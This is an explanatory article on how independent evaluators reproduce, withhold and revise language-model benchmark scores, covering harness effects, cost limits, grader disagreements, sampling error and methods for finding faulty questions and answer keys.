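# Independent language-model benchmark scores: how they are reproduced, withheld and revised

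## What an independent benchmark score is and who publishes one

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to several models and compare the results. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links a 25-year slump in AI research to poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark, and the recovery to a 2012 image-recognition contest. Today developers, buyers, journalists and governments use benchmark scores to judge which model is ahead and how fast the field is moving.

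A developer that launches a model usually publishes scores from its own tests, called self-reported scores. An independent score comes from a test run by an organisation that did not develop the model. The two do not always agree, but they were close for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026. OpenAI reported a score of 99.99% on a puzzle benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. It also cited a score of 99.9% from the benchmark's creator, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the model in a particularly powerful set-up (Fortune, 2026).

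### From one question to a percentage

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Each problem is stored with its correct answer, the answer key. The prompt, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reproduces in full, contains the problem and the rules of the test. The model may reason at length and run Python code. Everything it reads and writes counts towards a limit of 1,000,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and once it has used 660,000 it must answer in its next message. It answers by submitting a small Python function that returns the result within 30 seconds.

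A grader then decides whether the answer is correct. For FrontierMath, the grader is a script that compares the result with the answer key and awards one point or none. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) explains that the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one. Coding benchmarks run the model's program against a set of tests, and some question-and-answer benchmarks use a second language model as the judge. Some graders also require a specific answer format. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question, Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because the model often failed to write its answer in the required format.

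The score is the share of items answered correctly. Its margin of error depends mostly on the number of items. For a share *p* of *n* items, the standard error is about √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on 290 FrontierMath problems, which gives an error of 3 percentage points, and 19% on the 48 hardest, which gives 6, the same margins as in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. According to the same page, Epoch marked ten of the 290 problems as wrong because the connection to the model kept failing, even after at least ten retries.

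The prompt, the Python tool and the token limit are all part of the harness (often called the "scaffold"), the software around a model during a test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software. Anthropic ran one Claude model on the same coding tasks in the same harness under six different limits on the test computer's resources, and the model's success rate rose as the limits loosened.

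Scores also depend on reasoning effort, which is how much computation a model is set to use before it answers. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 41% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium. The way attempts are counted matters too. By October 2025 the best single run on FrontierMath had scored 29%, but 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025).

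Evaluators keep many items secret because a developer could otherwise train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Twelve of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, and the rest form a private test set. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, so ARC Prize keeps a semi-private set for such models. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains that o3 could not use the machines where ARC Prize keeps its fully private set, because o3 needs an internet connection to OpenAI. Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check, since they can read Epoch's full records of a FrontierMath run only for the public questions.

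The scores appear on a leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Some leaderboards rank models by one benchmark, and others by a composite index, a single number that combines results from several benchmarks. Epoch AI builds its index from 59 benchmarks and reports it for 264 models. Rankings change over time. According to Epoch AI's *o3*, o3 ranked first when it came out in April 2025 and 83rd of 240 by May 2026.

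### Three meanings of "reproducible"

When people call a score reproducible, they may mean that someone else could get the same number by rerunning the same setup, that someone could get it with a new setup built from scratch, or that the conclusion, such as one model beating another, would hold on a new set of test items. A score can pass one of these checks and fail the others.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has standard terms for the first two. A result is "reproduced" when a different team gets it with the original team's materials, and "replicated" when a different team gets it with its own materials. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two words, so older papers may use them the other way round.

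Even rerunning a benchmark with the same setup gives a slightly different score, because language models choose their words partly at random. Epoch ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond with various prompts and settings and got averages from 74% to 80%. It saw variation of that size even without changing the setup. With commercial models, an exact rerun may be impossible because the developer can change the model or its servers without changing the model's name. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) states that anyone can regenerate its questions exactly, but that its results are only partly reproducible. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) concludes that repeating a study after such changes fits neither of the ACM's definitions.

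Epoch came close to a test of the second kind with GPT-5 Pro. Its staff first typed the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems into the model's web app, with web search switched on, and later ran them through Epoch's usual harness. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% both times, or six problems. But the two runs together solved eight different problems, so only four were common to both. The score held up far better than the list of solved problems did. (By the ACM's definition this was not a replication, since one team did both.)

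The evidence suggests that model rankings carry over to new test items better than percentage scores do. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared how models ranked on its public and held-out tasks and found a Kendall's tau of 0.87 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones), so about 93 of every 100 pairs of models kept their order. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes the same point about image recognition, where models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others, although their error rates do not carry over. It is therefore safer to conclude from a leaderboard that model A beats model B than that model A solves 38% of similar problems.

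### The main evaluators

Epoch AI is a research institute funded mainly by philanthropic grants and donations. It runs some benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond, and collects other organisations' results on a public website. For most models, it runs GPQA Diamond 16 times and averages the scores.

METR, also a nonprofit, studies how much work AI systems can do on their own. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed METR's time horizons as 1 hour 17 minutes for OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from April 2025, and 17 hours 25 minutes for the best model.

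The ARC Prize Foundation, a third nonprofit, makes the ARC-AGI benchmarks from puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. It publishes the cost per task beside each score.

Two of the evaluators, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, are companies. Artificial Analysis runs well-known benchmarks on a wide range of models and combines the results into a composite index. It also measures price and speed, which is useful to buyers. Vals AI concentrates on professional work such as law, finance and software engineering. Researchers also use its results. For example, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) checked its own ranking of models against data from the Vals AI leaderboard for SWE-bench, among others.

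The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests whether models could help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how well their safeguards hold. It runs some of these tests before a model's release. It does not aim to rank every model on the market. It influences ordinary benchmark scores partly through Inspect, the free testing software it created, which Epoch uses for its runs.

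*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* observes that Epoch and Artificial Analysis test models after release, but that their scores are not the ones people cite most.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Mark Chen, who led research at the company, said that every model then on offer scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computation per answer (quoted in BusinessGhana). Epoch had not run that test. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he believed OpenAI's report was accurate but that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model itself (reported in The Decoder). OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and two days later Epoch published its own result of about 10%.

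Both scores could be correct because the tests differed in several ways. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, adapted for chat and other products, and that it had less computation available. Epoch suspected that OpenAI had also used a more powerful harness. OpenAI had used a version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, while Epoch used one with 290.

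The new items can hardly explain the whole gap. A quarter of 180 is 45 problems. If the larger set included those 45 and the released model had solved only those, it would still have scored about 16%. ARC Prize's results point to the model and the computation instead, because its test did not change. On the same 100 semi-private puzzles, the preview had scored 76%, or 88% with the limits on computation lifted, while the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. This comparison is also imperfect, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and said that it did not train the released model on it directly. Some of the drop may come from that difference in training.

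OpenAI's December chart also showed a second, lower figure for o3 on FrontierMath, which matched Epoch's result. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) recalls that in the company's charts for its previous model, o1, solid bars stood for a single attempt and shaded bars for a majority vote among 64. If the o3 chart followed the same convention, the 25% needed many attempts per problem. Either way, OpenAI got the headline 25% from an internal version at great expense, while Epoch's 10%, less than half as high, was for the model that buyers could use. Epoch's result could not refute OpenAI's, because nobody outside the company had the model and harness needed to rerun the December test.

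Gaps this large are not typical. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with the published ones for the best models of eight developers and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch's. The average difference across the seven was about one point. With error margins of two or three points, that is too small to show inflation, but the comparison cannot rule out a small amount. GPQA Diamond is also easy to reproduce, since it requires little more than a prompt and a one-letter answer. Two honest testers' scores can differ much more on tests that involve tools, token limits and long runs.

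### The evaluator's decisions

The o3 dispute was hard to settle mainly because OpenAI had not published enough about its December run. An evaluator therefore starts by deciding what to record: the exact model, the harness, the reasoning effort, the version of the benchmark and the number of attempts. The evaluator then checks the answer key and the grader, because an error in either can make a score wrong even when the run itself went well. After that, the evaluator scores the attempts, including difficult cases such as the ten Gemini problems that never got an answer.

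The evaluator then decides whether to publish the score. In April 2025 ARC Prize kept o3's high-effort result off its leaderboard because the model had returned answers to just 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but it tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first, so the figure would have overstated the model's performance. Errors can also surface long after publication, and the evaluator must then decide which old scores to correct. In June 2026, nineteen months after FrontierMath's launch, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

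## What to record so that others can reproduce a score

An evaluator can help prevent disputes like the one over o3 by recording the conditions in this table, each of which can change a score.

| What to record | How it can move the score |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version and set of items | Corrected, removed or easier items change how many a model can solve. |
| Exact model and serving provider | One name can cover several builds, and companies that serve the same model set different limits. |
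| Prompt | The wording affects what the model writes down and in what format. |
| Harness | It determines what the model remembers from one step to the next. |
| Tools | Code execution or web search can turn a hard item into an easy one. |
| Reasoning effort | More computation usually raises the score, but not always. |
| Limits on tokens, time and cost | A model that runs out before answering gets nothing for the item. |
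| Number of runs and how they combine | An average, a best attempt and "right every time" give different numbers. |
| Grader and its settings | Two graders can mark the same answer differently. |
| Date | Models, servers and prices change while the names stay the same. |

One sentence in a prompt can affect how models respond. In its first prompt for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize told models that their "entire reply will be carried to the next turn". According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT and Gemini models replied with only a move, such as "ACTION1", and so left themselves no notes. In June 2026 ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to invite notes explicitly. It did not retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000, so their scores are based on a different prompt from later scores.

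The same model can receive different input depending on which provider serves it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test on long PDF documents in which models receive an image of each page at 150 dots per inch. If a provider limits the size of requests, Artificial Analysis lowers the resolution, to as little as 72 dots per inch.

A short configuration file can hold much of what others need to reproduce a score. ARC Prize keeps one for each model, listing the provider, its dated name for the model (for example "gpt-4o-2024-11-20"), the output limit, the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words) and the prices on a stated date.

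### Epoch's record for FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath page is a good example to follow. It gives the full prompt, the token limits and the exact versions of the eight Python libraries that a model may use. The versions matter because a newer algebra library may finish a calculation that an older one cannot. Each call to the Python tool can run for up to 30 seconds, and the tool keeps nothing between calls, so the model has to define its variables again. The prompt also advises the model to make a plan, summarise progress and check the answer before submitting it, so a rerun without that advice is a slightly different test.

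Epoch links to its code, keeps a dated changelog and leaves the old version of the benchmark online. It also states that its figures are for the private problems unless otherwise noted. However, it describes the hardware for its time limits only as "typical commodity hardware" for 2025, so a calculation that takes 25 seconds on Epoch's machine might time out on a slower one.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

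On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness has moved scores more than changing the model often does. Each item is a simple game with several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to learn them from its own moves. ARC Prize keeps 25 games public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, explains how the benchmark is scored. Ten members of the public tried each game, and their results set *h*, the typical number of actions a person needs to complete each level. A model that completes the level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², so it gets 25% if it needs twice as many actions as a person and 1% if it needs ten times as many. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted actions,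 including those a model takes because it forgets what it has learned.

A model can earn a small bonus for beating people. The report's text caps a level's score at 115%, but its printed formula squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%. Anyone who wants to reproduce a score exactly needs the code as well as the description.

### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, a record at the time. OpenAI thought the score was strangely low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, and blamed the harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and brief notes in the conversation. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software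 also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One retained the reasoning between actions. The other, compaction, summarised old messages instead of dropping them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. (OpenAI also set its limit at 175,000 tokens rather than characters, which it considers nearly the same, because most of the text is grids that take about one token per character.)

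The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two scores probably come from different sets of games. Sol's score came from the public games, while Opus 5 had roughly quadrupled a 7.8% record set on the semi-private ones. Sol had done better on the public games even in the original harness.

ARC Prize first replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Its co-founder François Chollet then ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use. According to The Decoder, he conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

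### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning state between requests and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run.

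| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

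The same model's best scores on the same games were 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. Those scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap was still 36 points when both harnesses used maximum effort. The effect of effort also depended on the harness. Scores differed by 45 points between the worst and best effort levels in the Standard harness, but by only three in the Provider Adapter. Runs in the Provider Adapter cost less at higher effort, probably because the model needed fewer moves.

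Readers soon compared scores across the two conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

### A common harness or the provider's own

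A common harness is useful because it holds everything but the model constant. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general system should be able to learn a new game without special help. To support this, its technical report describes an experiment in which ARC Prize took harnesses that researchers had built around a few public games and tried them on others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without that harness.

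That is good evidence against harnesses tuned to particular games, but much weaker evidence against retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI developed for general use. A minimal interface also puts a developer at a disadvantage if it switches off a feature that its models rely on more than other developers' models do. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a conversation, and customers normally use them that way, so the score in the provider's harness is more useful to a buyer.

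An evaluator who tests a model with the developer's own harness depends on the developer to explain how to run the test. For its evaluation of Sol, METR (2026) received a guide from OpenAI on setting up Codex, the company's coding harness. Developers with more staff to tune their harnesses and write such guides may also get better scores.

ARC Prize decided to report and label both results from then on. This departs from its April technical report, which had kept harnesses off the official leaderboard. The new policy is better because a 36-point difference is too large to leave to a footnote and the two results measure different things.

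The labels also have to cover tools. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could execute code. Astra wrote software for each game, including a maze solver and a program to predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such help.

### Run costs and the $10,000 limit

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* limits the cost of each semi-private run to $10,000. All twelve Astra runs exceeded that limit. The cheapest cost $17,332, the most expensive cost almost five times the limit, and the twelve together cost about $359,000. On 9 September, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still carried a note that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000. The limit was still in the testing policy on 23 November, although by then ARC Prize had added a description of the two harnesses and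 a link to Astra's results.

Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception before Astra. It went over the limit in June, and ARC Prize announced that it would set a hard maximum per game. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, puts the cost of Sol's maximum-effort run at close to $20,000. ARC Prize was stricter in 2025. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported that o3's best result had disappeared from the leaderboard, which cited the same limit. That result cost $456,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

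ARC Prize gives no reason for the Astra exception in its results post, its policy or its leaderboard notes. Under the policy, the selection criteria can change, and earlier entries may not meet them. The technical report had estimated that a full test of a strong model would cost tens of thousands of dollars. To save money, the test stops a model after five times the human number of actions on a level. The $10,000 figure may be left over from cheaper benchmarks.

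The stated limit of $10,000 for 55 games allows about $182 per game, but Astra's runs cost between $315 and $905. Anyone who reran the test and stopped at that limit would have to count the unfinished games as wrong, as the leaderboard notes require, and could get a much lower score.

### The choice of judge in Omni-MATH-2

Changing the grader can change a ranking even when the models' answers stay the same. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) gave five models 4,181 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH-2, their cleaned version of an older benchmark. They then graded the same answers with both OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, an inexpensive open-source model that the original benchmark's creators had trained for the job.

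| Model | Score with Omni-Judge | Score with GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro moved from third place to first, while Kimi K2 Thinking hardly moved, so applying the same correction to every model could not turn one column into the other.

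To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. They set aside cases with faulty problems or answer keys, and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. Usually it had rejected an answer that was equal to the answer key but written differently, such as (3 + √93)/6 when the key had 1/2 + √93/6. The judges also disagreed more on harder problems. For Gemini, the gap between the two judges' scores grew from 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems to 12.0 on the hardest.

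The mathematicians checked only disagreements over one model's answers, so they did not measure how often both judges made the same mistake. Even so, the result shows that "graded by a language model" is not an adequate description. Ballon and colleagues give the exact version of GPT-5 mini and the source of its prompt, and record that Omni-Judge could write at most 300 tokens. For AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis uses one panel of three models for pass-or-fail checks and another three for comparing two submissions, and it names all six with their effort levels. It assigns each pass-or-fail check to the same judge every time, so that two models do not get different marks merely because they had different judges.

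### Sampling error and run-to-run variation

Even a perfect record cannot make a score on a small test precise. FrontierMath's hardest tier has 43 problems, 41 of which are not public. If a model solves 30 of those 41, or 73%, the standard error is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 41) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, from 59% to 87%.

Those 7 points are an estimate of how much the score might have differed if Epoch had chosen 41 other problems of the same kind. Run-to-run variation is how much the score changes when the same model repeats the same problems, and it can be much smaller. If a model always solves 25 of the problems, never solves six, and solves each of the other ten half the time, it averages 30 correct answers, and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6 problems, or 3.9 points.

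Averaging 16 runs would cut that variation to about 1 point. But the standard error for problems of this kind in general would fall only from 6.9 points to 5.8, because the model would still have been tested on just 41 of them. Repeated runs are useful for checking whether a new prompt or harness changes the score on a fixed set of items, but they are a poor substitute for more items when estimating how the model does on such problems in general.

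Evaluators differ in how many times they run a test. Artificial Analysis runs its 3,000-question knowledge test once and a set of 40 hard science problems five times. The extra runs make sense because chance affects the score more on a small set. ARC Prize uses a single run. Four more runs of each Astra configuration would have cost another $1.4 million.

A single run was enough to show the effect of the harness. Scores on individual games lie between 0 and 1, so the usual formula gives an upper limit of 6.5 points for the standard error of a 62.7% score on 55 games. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of 36 points, but the differences among the six Provider Adapter scores mean little. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and only 17.5% at low effort, which is harder to interpret. That gap is about twice its maximum standard error, so it may be real, but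 checking would mean repeating both runs, at a cost of about $88,000.

The evaluator also has to state how it combines several attempts. In 2024, ARC Prize measured 76% for the o3 preview with six samples per puzzle and 88% with 1,024. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, asks easy questions repeatedly and gives credit only if every answer is right. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model succeeded on 92.4% of the question families. When one correct answer was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. The number of attempts matters a great deal under the stricter rule, because a model with a 99% chance of answering correctly each time has a 90% chance of getting ten out of ten but only a 37% chance of getting a hundred out of a hundred.

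### Checking scores on private items

Outsiders cannot rerun a test without its questions, but evaluators can still let them check much of the work. With ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, anyone with the necessary access keys can run the ARC-AGI-3 harness on the available games and get a scorecard and a recording of every step. Outsiders can also use Epoch's code and its logs for the public FrontierMath problems to check its work. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis publishes its prompts, the software that runs the models, and a sample dataset.

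This openness helped in the Sol dispute. OpenAI could inspect ARC Prize's harness and the model's attempts, find the discarded reasoning and measure its effect using only public games, so ARC Prize did not have to reveal a private one.

Public items are only a rough guide to private ones. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from semi-private games and publishes replays from public ones, so readers can see how the models play but not the games that produced the scores.

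ARC Prize's documents conflict on whether the public or semi-private games are harder. The technical report and the June post on Opus 4.8 describe the public games as easier, while the testing policy says they are harder and that scores should be higher on the semi-private set. Scores under the Standard harness fit the technical report. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% and about 1.5%. The conflict matters because ARC Prize compares the two scores when it verifies outside submissions. For ARC-AGI-3 it accepts a difference of up to 15 points, which is a weak check on any system that scores below 15% on both.

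Outsiders also have to trust that the private answer keys are right, that the grader applied them properly and that the published run was the only one. ARC Prize has an independent academic panel, but it reviews the testing policy rather than every result. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model might use tools on its developer's servers without ARC Prize knowing. When ARC Prize uses the Provider Adapter, it cannot read the reasoning state it passes back to Astra, so only OpenAI can check exactly what the model remembered between moves.

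## How to find faulty questions, answer keys and graders

A score can be reproducible and still wrong, because every rerun uses the same questions and the same answer key. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety describes checking its set-up for that coding benchmark by reproducing OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4. The match was good evidence that the set-up worked, but it didn't test whether the tasks were sound. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Mathematics benchmarks have similar problems, as Epoch's June revision of FrontierMath showed.

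### Kinds of fault and their effect on scores

| Fault | Usual effect on a model's score |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Down for a model that answers correctly, up for one that makes the same mistake as the key |
| Missing assumption, figure or rule | Down, unless the model guesses what is missing or has seen the original |
| Ambiguous wording | Down for a model that picks a different reading from the author's |
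| Grader or tests that reject correct work | Down |
| Grader or tests that accept wrong work | Up |
| Leaked answers | Up |

MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, has a question about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that all twelve models in a recent study answered that only net exports fall. They were marked wrong, but their answer is correct because the purchase adds the same amount to consumption as it subtracts from net exports, leaving GDP unchanged.

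Missing information usually lowers scores too. When Ballon and colleagues cleaned the Omni-MATH problems, they found 61 that had a figure in the original contest, and most of the figures were missing. One problem required the perimeter of a shape in a missing figure. GPT-5's response requested the figure, and the grader marked it wrong. Another 115 problems require a proof, although the key holds only a short answer such as "Yes, proven". But one problem requires the smallest positive integer that appears in no problem statement of a 2023 contest. Nobody could work that out without the question sheets, yet GPT-5 gave the right answer. It may have guessed, or its training data may have included the contest.

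An ambiguous question can give a higher score to a model that misunderstands it. AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, tests whether models write stereotypes about women with a prompt that asks for a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is slang for a woman. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, note that models did better if they missed the slang and wrote about the animal.

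Grader faults can affect many items at once. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". An earlier revision, which looked only for wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions, found faults in 88 of 997 items. Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults and found about 30 of the first 100 items invalid, 28 of them because of grading. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) reports that, on benchmarks combining images and text, changing only the rule for unreadable answers shifted the accuracy of identical outputs by up to 22 percentage points. The rule made no difference for models that always replied with a clean letter.

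These faults matter most when scores are high. If 10% of items reject correct answers, a perfect model scores 90%, and a true gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to about 9. A model with a recorded score of 92% fails only 8% of items, and faulty items could account for most of those failures.

### Reviewing a random sample

A random sample is the best way to estimate how common faults are, because the choice of items does not depend on how any model answered. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated from an expert review of sampled questions that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. The rate varied widely by subject, and in virology reviewers found faults in 57% of the questions they examined, including wrong answer keys in 33%.

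A small sample can miss a high error rate. Suppose a reviewer checks 25 random items and finds two faulty ones. The observed rate is 8%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 26%, so a quarter of the benchmark could be faulty.

A benchmark can also have many faulty items even if a small random sample contains none. If a share *p* of a large benchmark is faulty, the chance that *n* random items are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest fault rate that is still plausible after a clean sample, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. That rate is 14% for 20 items, 4.9% for 60 and 1% for 300.

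*From Small to Large* (2026) gave twelve models 3,076 medical questions, then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit 612 of the answer keys. The audit included 60 questions drawn at random from those that all twelve models had solved, and found no faults in them. That result doesn't rule out a fault rate of 4.9%, which would mean about 70 faulty questions, since all twelve models had solved almost half of the 3,076.

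The interval also assumes that the reviewer notices every fault in the sample. If reviewers notice half, a true rate of 20% will look like 10% however many items they check. Ballon and colleagues had a mathematician go through every Omni-MATH problem twice, and edited 647 of the 4,428. When they later examined 100 grader disagreements, 14 still involved a dataset error, usually a wrong or incomplete key. Some ambiguities became apparent only when someone tried to solve the problem.

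Faulty questions are hard to find partly because checking them takes time. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, spent only a few minutes on each question. The research organisation FutureHouse later judged about 29% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers to be wrong or misleading, based on published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

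### Flagging items with odd response patterns

Reviewing every item is expensive, so Truong and colleagues used models' existing results to decide which items experts should look at first. They start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, where 1 marks a correct answer and 0 an incorrect one. Their main assumption is that a model's number of correct answers contains all the information in its results about its ability. Evaluators already make this assumption when they publish a single percentage per model.

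If that holds, and if answers to different items are independent once ability is fixed, the results must follow the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing. The chance that model *i* solves item *j* is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the item's difficulty. On every item, the chance of success rises with ability. Success on any two items should therefore go together, because the stronger models do better on both.

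If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the shares of models that solve both of two items, only the first, only the second, and neither, the covariance between scores on the two items is *ad* − *bc*. For 80 models in groups of 40, 10, 20 and 10, it is (40 × 10 − 10 × 20) / 80², or about +0.03. If the first item has a wrong key, strong models lose the point and some weak ones gain it by luck. The groups might then be 5, 15, 45 and 15, which gives a covariance of (5 × 15 − 15 × 45) / 80², or about −0.09. Under the Rasch model, the covariance can be negative only because of sampling noise.

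The size of a covariance also depends on how hard the items are, so the researchers convert it to a tetrachoric correlation. This assumes that an answer is marked right when a hidden, normally distributed quantity crosses a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the two items' hidden quantities. The tetrachoric correlation always has the same sign as *ad* − *bc*. The researchers then average each item's correlations with all the other items and send the items with the lowest averages to experts. They also tried two related statistics, including the plain correlation between an item and the total score. Each statistic revealed some faults that the others did not.

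For each of nine benchmarks, the method used results from 40 to 91 models to flag the 50 most suspicious items, which experts then reviewed. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 flagged items (84%) had real flaws. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) gives 84% as the rate across all nine benchmarks, but the paper gives it as the maximum. On GSM8K, the expert found 16 faulty items that the earlier revision had missed. Such corrections can greatly change a model's rank. DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom on the original GSM8K and second from the top on the revised version.

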